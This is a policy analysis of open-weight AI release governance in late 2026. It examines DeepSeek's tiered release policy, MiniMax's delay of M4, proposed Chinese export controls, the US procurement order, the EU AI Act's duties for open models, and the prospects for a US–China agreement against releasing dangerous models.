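| Starting point | 60 | 80 | 61 | L2 |
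| A rival opens a model that scores 62 | 62 | 80 | 61 | L1 |
| Starting point | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| A closed developer reaches 95 | 60 | 95 | 82 | L2 |

The model that scores 61 initially needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once a rival publishes a model that scores 62, the first model needs neither, even though it hasn't changed. DeepSeek could sometimes avoid both requirements just by waiting, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both raised the highest level of hacking ability among open models in the second half of 2026.

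Marginal risk usually justifies this loosening, because criminals can already download the model that scored 62. But if that model needs dozens of specialised processors and the one that scored 61 runs on a home computer, the lower-scoring model could add considerable risk, even though its score alone would place it in L1.

The change from L3 to L2 is harder to defend. A closed model that scores 95 adds nothing new to download, so publishing the model that scores 82 would still raise the best open score by 22 points. DeepSeek would still have to carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval, but it would no longer face the explicit ban on publishing without a recorded safety margin. One possible justification is that defenders could use the stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them with the open one. That would help only defenders who have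 access to the closed model and enough time to install the fixes. This justification is weak in biology, where a defence may take years to develop.

These changes matter because open-weight developers' models would seldom reach L3, since they are usually months behind in hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network, so a model that only matched GPT-6 Astra could be classed as L2 even if it met OpenAI's Critical threshold. The L2 analysis therefore has to provide most of the protection against a dangerous release.

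L1 can also include dangerous models. The best downloadable models have probably reached OpenAI's High level for hacking, so a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could reach it too and still qualify for ordinary release.

Rivals with looser rules make this worse. On the invented scale, Moonshot could publish a model that scores 79 without breaking its aim of not extending the frontier of cyberattack ability. DeepSeek could then publish a model that scores 78 as L1. Without Moonshot's release, DeepSeek's model would have been 18 points above the best open model and would have needed a red-line analysis.

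DeepSeek's policy partly guards against this drift. For each type of harm, staff record its severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The record of cumulative contributions could expose a series of small increases that add up to a large one, but recording them doesn't limit them. ChinaTechNews describes the open baseline as the strongest model available at the time, and none of the detailed accounts mentions a fixed starting point.

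The L1 rule also limits how much of the drift DeepSeek can cause by itself. An L1 model is by definition weaker than one already available, so it can't raise the highest open score in that area. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, any model that beat the best open one would first have to pass a red-line analysis. The danger comes from developers that don't follow such a policy, and from analyses that clear a model by mistake. DeepSeek could remove most of this danger by requiring a red-line analysis for every model above some fixed level of ability, whatever its rivals had released.

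### Expert judgement and private safety margins

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. This is reasonable because benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and OpenAI also defines its High and Critical levels in words.

Relying on judgement also gives the company room to choose the result it wants. GLM-5.3's test results were mixed, so an evaluator who relied on its score for finding flaws might have placed it in L3 for hacking, while one who averaged all the tests might have chosen L2. DeepSeek could reduce this freedom by naming its tests before it sees the scores.

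The safety margin for L3 models raises a similar problem, because DeepSeek records it internally and has not committed to publishing the full analysis. A useful margin has to cover both the error in the test and later improvements by users. On the invented scale, suppose the red line for hacking is at 90 and a model scores 82, which leaves a margin of 8. If the test could be wrong by 5 points, the model's true score might be 87, and better agent software could add another 6 points in the year after release, taking it to 93. Outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek's margin is large enough unless they see the numbers.

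DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short public description, with every general-purpose model. In it, the company must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any outside tests, and give its reasons for the release. This is more than many open-weight developers publish. Readers could notice if the explanations became less detailed as the models became more capable.

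The ethics committee is also less independent than its size suggests. Its seven or more members work for the company, and some come from teams that would benefit from a popular release. They see the same test results, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Outside experts could help, but the committee decides whether to invite them.

Zhidongxi reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the August version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls than in earlier versions but continuing gaps during long tasks. DeepSeek deserves credit for commissioning a test that might have embarrassed it. But Concordia's findings came out about three months after DeepSeek published V4-Pro's weights in August,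 too late to affect that release. An outside assessment has to finish before the committee decides if it is to work as a check.

DeepSeek's policy includes security measures against theft and unauthorised release of the weights it withholds, since a thief could publish them and the release couldn't be undone. The company has fewer options after an authorised release. It will monitor public reports and research for problems and take complaints through a published contact address. It also relies on licence and usage terms that cover the four kinds of harm, but the MIT licence it normally uses allows almost any use.

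### When a refusal would cost DeepSeek money

Liu doubts that AI companies will keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The size of that conflict depends on the tier. In the decision rule's illustrative numbers, a developer near the frontier would keep its model closed anyway, so it would lose nothing from a rule against publishing an L3 model. A developer further behind would lose 40 by keeping its model closed. L2 covers many models from such developers, so the committee is likely to face its hardest commercial decisions there.

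DeepSeek is better placed than most of its rivals to accept such a loss, because Liang has kept control and puts research ahead of short-term profit. That control would also let Liang overrule a cautious committee. Separate approval for releasing a model's weights and for selling it as a service reduces the loss from refusing a release, since DeepSeek can still sell the service while keeping the weights private.

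DeepSeek's policy is only days old, so the absence of a refused release is not yet evidence against it. Closed developers have recently given stronger signs of caution by delaying their own work. Liu reports that OpenAI has said it paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. DeepSeek would give a comparable sign if it delayed, altered or withheld a finished model that it had wanted to publish, and explained why.

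### MiniMax's delay of M4

MiniMax began selling access to M4 in early December without releasing the weights. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), the company plans to publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to complete within weeks. Unlike Alibaba with Qwen4-Max, MiniMax has cited safety as its reason for withholding the weights.

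Customers can already use M4 through MiniMax's API and its programming tool, MiniMax Code. MiniMax has therefore accepted the risks of hosting M4, unlike a developer that keeps a model internal because it considers even a monitored service too risky. MiniMax still has to decide whether to offer M4 for download. DeepSeek's policy also treats hosting and downloads separately.

MiniMax's launch post for M4 places the model at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it examined, including programming and recursive self-improvement ("RSI"). DeepSeek counts self-improvement as part of loss of control. If MiniMax's description is right, DeepSeek's rules would put M4 in L2 or above for loss of control and require a red-line analysis before anyone could download it. M4's tier in hacking or biology could be different, because MiniMax tested the model for usefulness and not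 danger in the launch post.

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than Qwen3.8-Max. Few individuals could run a model that large at home, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines. MiniMax says M4 needs a quarter as much memory per token of conversation as the previous version, which would also make a downloaded copy cheaper for an attacker to run.

MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and then merged them, so it might be able to leave a dangerous specialism out of the version it publishes. Leaving out hacking would have a limited effect, since a model that is very good at programming already has many of the necessary skills.

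MiniMax has set a target of a few weeks for M4's release without waiting for the test results, which suggests that it expects the model to pass. A few weeks is enough for some useful outside tests. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 within a week, but could run only two tests on the hosted model. M4's evaluators could face the same limits unless MiniMax gives them the weights. They would also need the weights, or a way to fine-tune the model, to find out what it could do with its refusals removed. TechNode's report names no evaluators and no result that would stop the release.

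The delay also helps MiniMax commercially, because other hosts can't compete for M4's customers until the weights are public. A delay of a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of caution, though MiniMax may well be sincere about the tests. Publishing the test results with the weights, or extending the delay after a bad result, would be stronger evidence.

The complaints about M2.7's licence showed that MiniMax has reasons not to wait too long. If a rival released a comparable open-weight model first, M4 would attract fewer outside users when MiniMax published its weights. If M4 had a bad test result, MiniMax could still sell it as a service and publish a weaker version for download.

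## How governments could stop a release

MiniMax decides for itself when M4 has passed its safety tests, but it has to tell the government before it publishes the weights. Since October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they send certain advanced AI technology abroad, and M4 is large enough to be covered. Companies don't need permission under this rule, but registering gives officials the advance notice they need to stop a release.

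### What Beijing could already do

China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in China. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The rules don't cover research and development that doesn't involve offering a service to the public in China, so they may not apply to a company that only uploads weights to a foreign site. People abroad could then download and run a model even if the rules kept it out of Chinese chat applications.

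The laws on technology exports go further. Han Kun Law Offices' *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), a guide for Chinese AI companies expanding overseas, describes two parallel systems. One bans or restricts the export of technologies on a published list, and the other controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Han Kun's lawyers find that officials increasingly look at whether technology has in substance left China, even if its owner hasn't changed.

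Beijing can also use security reviews, as it did with the start-up Manus. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that Manus built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December 2025 agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the deal, and in August Manus said it had ended the agreement. Beijing was evidently willing to block the sale even though the company had already left the country. But the process took about eight months and worked because companies can cancel a sale, whereas a review of weights would have to finish before the developer published them.

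An informal instruction would be quicker. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release by "legal or other means", and a company that needs official goodwill would find it hard to refuse. Outsiders might see only a delay, which the company could explain on commercial grounds. Officials may therefore intervene more often than the public record shows, though probably not routinely, given the number of Chinese releases in 2026.

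### The Commerce Ministry's proposal

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The ministries' announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Companies may not export a banned technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one.

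Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft list item by item. It restricts a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The ministries also want to restrict models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and ban the export of those trained on the more sensitive "core data", if a company offers them as a service. Saillofest (2026) notes in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* that the controls on large models cover their weights and source code.

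According to Rong, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The three conditions identify models that are expensive or highly rated, but not necessarily dangerous. A small model unusually good at biology could meet none of them. The top-ten cutoff also shifts, as DeepSeek's own tiers do, because a model in ninth place can drop to eleventh when two rivals improve.

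Two other items on the list come closer to restricting AI by capability. The ministries would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which finds flaws and turns published fixes into working exploits. The ban could cover GLM-5.3 itself if read broadly, or only tools built for attack if read narrowly. The ministry's public explanation doesn't make clear which reading applies to a general-purpose model, and this may be the most important question about the proposal for dangerous releases.

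### Whether open-source releases get automatic approval

English-language accounts reported that open-source technology would receive automatic approval. The Chinese text supports this, with some qualifications.

The main text of the announcement exempts only AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The Commerce Ministry's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A from the same day, addresses new releases. The spokesperson lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports covered by "自动许可等便利措施" (automatic licensing and similar conveniences), so that companies can "basically" export as soon as they report (基本实现"即报即出"). Xinhua, the state news agency, repeats the wording. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reads this as automatic licences for future open-source releases.

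The developer therefore still has to report a new release first, and the word "basically" leaves officials room for exceptions. Automatic licensing also seems to help only with restricted technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in consultations on the draft, told the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technology but cannot export banned technology at all (*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). If officials decided that a model was malicious-code technology, publishing it as open source probably wouldn't avoid the ban.

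For ordinary models, the proposal may even favour publication over a more controlled sale. Suppose a developer wants to install a closed model with 2 trillion parameters on one German manufacturer's servers. That is a restricted export, and the developer would need a licence without the open-source shortcut. If it published the same weights for everyone, the licence would be automatic. A rule meant to limit dangerous abilities would favour the controlled sale over publication.

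A developer that sells its model only as a hosted service would have nothing to report under the proposal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal does not cover access through an API. According to the spokesperson, it also excludes apps, websites and lightweight models that run on a user's own device.

The duty to register began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised list takes effect. The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the price. These details suit a sale to a named buyer, but a developer publishing weights has no single recipient and may charge nothing. The announcement's summary of the form includes nothing about safety tests. The form is consistent with the view of some analysts whom Brand and Lambert trust, who think the proposal is aimed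 more at deals like the sale of Manus than at frontier models.

Registration has not stopped open release so far. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek had also registered and then published. In November, with the rule in force, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open models at hacking.

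Brand and Lambert consider the alarm about the proposal overblown, and they are right about its immediate effect. The proposal matters in the longer term because officials would already have a licensing system, and could make open release harder by no longer granting licences automatically.

### What might make Beijing refuse

In July 2026, before the proposal, several analysts expected tighter rules, including Kristy Loke, Kendra Schaefer and Mark Witzke, whom Shen quoted. Their forecast has come only partly true. New controls followed within three months, but they contain no published safety test and exempt open releases, which were Witzke's main concern.

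Attacks on Chinese systems are the most plausible trigger. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson justifies the AI controls mainly by the danger that someone could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and mentions non-state groups that might get hold of it. Webster also finds this trigger plausible, but he wrote in August, when British and American tests still put Chinese models well behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made those results less reassuring. If officials were going to act on test results alone, its release would have been an obvious time to do so. They may be waiting for real damage in China, or they may judge that Chinese defenders gain enough from the same models.

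Webster doubts that China would stop open releases to protect political control. Many people outside China expect it to, because dissidents could use a downloaded model to organise without a censor monitoring them. Besides the surveillance and the cost of hardware described earlier, Webster notes that developers train political discipline into the weights before release, and that China's rules for domestic AI services are unusually well developed, particularly on censorship and monitoring. Webster also argues that if discontent ever grew too strong for the state to repress, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

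The argument about discipline in the weights is the weakest of these, because Perplexity showed that retraining can remove much of it. The hardware argument doesn't apply to small models such as Qwen3.8-27B. But Webster's conclusion holds without these two arguments, because a dissident with an uncensored model at home would still have to reach other people through monitored platforms, and a better model wouldn't change that.

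The loss of a strategic lead is a different kind of trigger because it depends on how valuable a model is. Yuyuan Tantian presents the new controls as a response to China's shift from defending itself against foreign technology blockades to having leading technology of its own to protect. The size and ranking conditions fit this motive well. As long as the best Chinese models trail the American ones by several months, publishing them gives away little that American laboratories don't already have. If a Chinese developer took the lead, Beijing would have more reason to keep its model at home. A restriction imposed for this strategic reason might have the same result as a safety rule, but it would not protect anyone from a dangerous model that was second-best.

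A biological or loss-of-control scare is harder to predict. The spokesperson says one purpose of the new rules is to keep AI under human control, which goes further than earlier plans did. The ministries also propose to ban the export of certain technologies involving pathogens, but they list this separately from AI, and the spokesperson doesn't mention models that help people make weapons. Even an accident abroad might change this, because neither a pathogen nor a model that copies itself would stop at the border. But any resulting restrictions would come too late to stop the release of the model that caused the accident.

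### The American order on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement. According to Brand and Lambert, the order covers DeepSeek's models as well as the company itself, so a civilian agency can't get around it by buying a DeepSeek model from an American host. Brand and Lambert find it unclear whether the order also covers models that other companies have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's models.

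The order stops some use of the model but not its publication. Private companies, universities and criminals can still download DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek's next notable step was to publish DeepInfer.

The US government has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after it was listed. The listing may slow the training of its next model, but it also leaves the company with less to lose by antagonizing the US government.

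The US government could pressure the sites that host model weights. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an order to take a model down, but the Chinese company Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope. A takedown would work best in the first hours after a release, before many people had downloaded the files.

American export law has tended not to restrict published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that China has now proposed. The framework exempted models with public weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it four months later. The United States and China have thus both written rules that are stricter about transferring weights privately than about publishing them.

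The United States could also restrict its own developers. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that this would probably not keep similar abilities from malicious actors elsewhere once capable models were freely available. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. His first point holds for abilities that people can already download. It is weaker for an ability like Astra's, which no open model had reached by early December, because an American company that released the first such model would be the source of the danger.

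### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some duties, including most of the technical documentation. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose systemic risk.

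The EU's computation threshold is a tenth of China's. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter in use per token of training text. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the EU's threshold after about 17.5 trillion tokens and China's after about 175 trillion. Alibaba trained the older Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used a similar amount for Qwen3.8-Max, the model is well above the EU's threshold and far below China's, and the Chinese proposal covers it only because of its size and ranking.

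The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code that the Commission endorsed names four risks to examine. They are nearly the same as those in DeepSeek's December policy, with radiological and nuclear weapons added.

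The EU AI Act doesn't forbid publishing weights, but a developer that can't reduce the risk of a downloadable model to an acceptable level would breach the Act by offering it in the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to restrict a hosted model would work, but a recall wouldn't remove copies of published weights that people had already downloaded.

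The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so it varies widely between developers. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 implies about $233 million a year, and 3% of that is $7 million, so its maximum would be €15 million. It spent almost twenty times that maximum on research in six months. Alibaba's annual sales are around 1 trillion yuan, so its maximum would be about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion), which might be more than it could earn from an open model.

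A developer can also try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU from its licence, as Baidu did with Ernie 5.5 Flash Base. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market can become responsible for the model instead. This protects European customers of that product, but anyone, including Europeans, can still download the model files from a site outside the EU. Chinese developers without offices or customers in Europe may decide that excluding the EU is cheaper than running the tests.

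### An agreement between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in the United States in September. Observers expected them to discuss AI safety at the second meeting, and on 28 September Caixin reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Three weeks later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that China favours talks with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. A rule against publishing certain models would have to start with talks like these, but an agreement to hold a dialogue is still far from such a rule.

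It is worthwhile for China or the United States to stop releases alone when the danger comes from developers' mistakes. Take the earlier illustration of five independent developers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and suppose that three are Chinese and two American. The chance that at least one publishes is 41%. It falls to 19% if only the Chinese developers stop, and to 27% if only the American ones do. Opponents of restrictions often argue that neither country should stop alone, because the other would publish anyway and collect the users. If the other country's developers are certain to publish on purpose, stopping alone only delays publication until they have an equivalent model.

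At the end of 2026, a Chinese halt on open releases would delay dangerous open models longer than an American one, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. An American halt would change little unless American open models caught up. A bargain between the two countries would be difficult because China would have to give up more. The strongest American developers already keep their flagship models closed, so they would lose almost nothing by promising not to publish them, while China would lose influence abroad and a way around its shortage of chips. Beijing would probably want something in return, perhaps looser controls on chips.

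A no-release rule is easier to verify than most arms control agreements because a breach is public. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a country has published a model, whereas checking that it hasn't secretly trained one might require inspecting its data centres. The difficulties in enforcing the rule come before and after publication.

The two governments would have to agree on what makes a model too dangerous to release, and then find out whether a model meets that description before it is published. Each could test its own developers' models by a shared method and exchange the results, but this relies on trust, since a government could hide a bad result. Alternatively, each side's testers could examine the other's models through a hosted service, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. They would learn less without the weights, which neither side is likely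 to hand over. Yuyuan Tantian points out that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so third countries could do some of the work. The simplest arrangement might use computing power or size to decide which models need a test, because those are easier to agree on than danger, and base the decision about release on the test results.

A government could break the rule by uploading weights anonymously and blaming a thief, so someone has to establish where published weights came from. To make this deception harder, developers could deposit a digital fingerprint of each withheld model with a neutral body, which could match it to a leaked file. A simple fingerprint would no longer match after fine-tuning, so investigators would also need to compare the weights themselves. Even if they identified the model with certainty, the other side could only retaliate, because the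 model would already be public. The rule would therefore depend on both countries protecting withheld weights from theft, including theft by each other.

The two governments would also have to decide how to treat private transfers of models. China has promised easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. China could give several members a withheld model without publishing it, and each additional holder would make a leak more likely.

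### How each measure changes a developer's decision

In the decision rule, these measures affect different terms, and most of them leave the choice to open intact.

| Measure | Effect on publication | What changes for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | None | Hosting in China costs more, so P falls slightly |
| Automatic export licence | A short delay | Almost nothing |
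| Chinese order or refused licence | Stops it | The option to open disappears |
| US order on DeepSeek | None | Fewer users and customers, so A and P both fall |
| EU duties | May restrict it in the EU | Testing costs, and a larger share of the harm (λ) |
| US–China no-release rule | Stops it if both governments enforce it | A rival's release (r) becomes less likely |

With the earlier numbers, a developer behind the frontier values opening at 60 and staying closed at 20. Losing some government customers won't change its decision. If the American order took 5 from the value of adoption and 2 from the profit of a closed service, opening would still be worth more, at 55 against 18. To change the decision on its own, a fine would have to be more than 40. If the developer expected regulators to impose the fine only one time in four, it would have to be more than 160.

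An agreement between governments can lower r, the chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model anyway. That can sway a developer that bears 20% of the harm, as in the earlier example. A developer that bears only 2% publishes regardless of what its rivals do, so a promise by the US or Chinese government doesn't change its decision until its own government forbids the release or makes it expensive.
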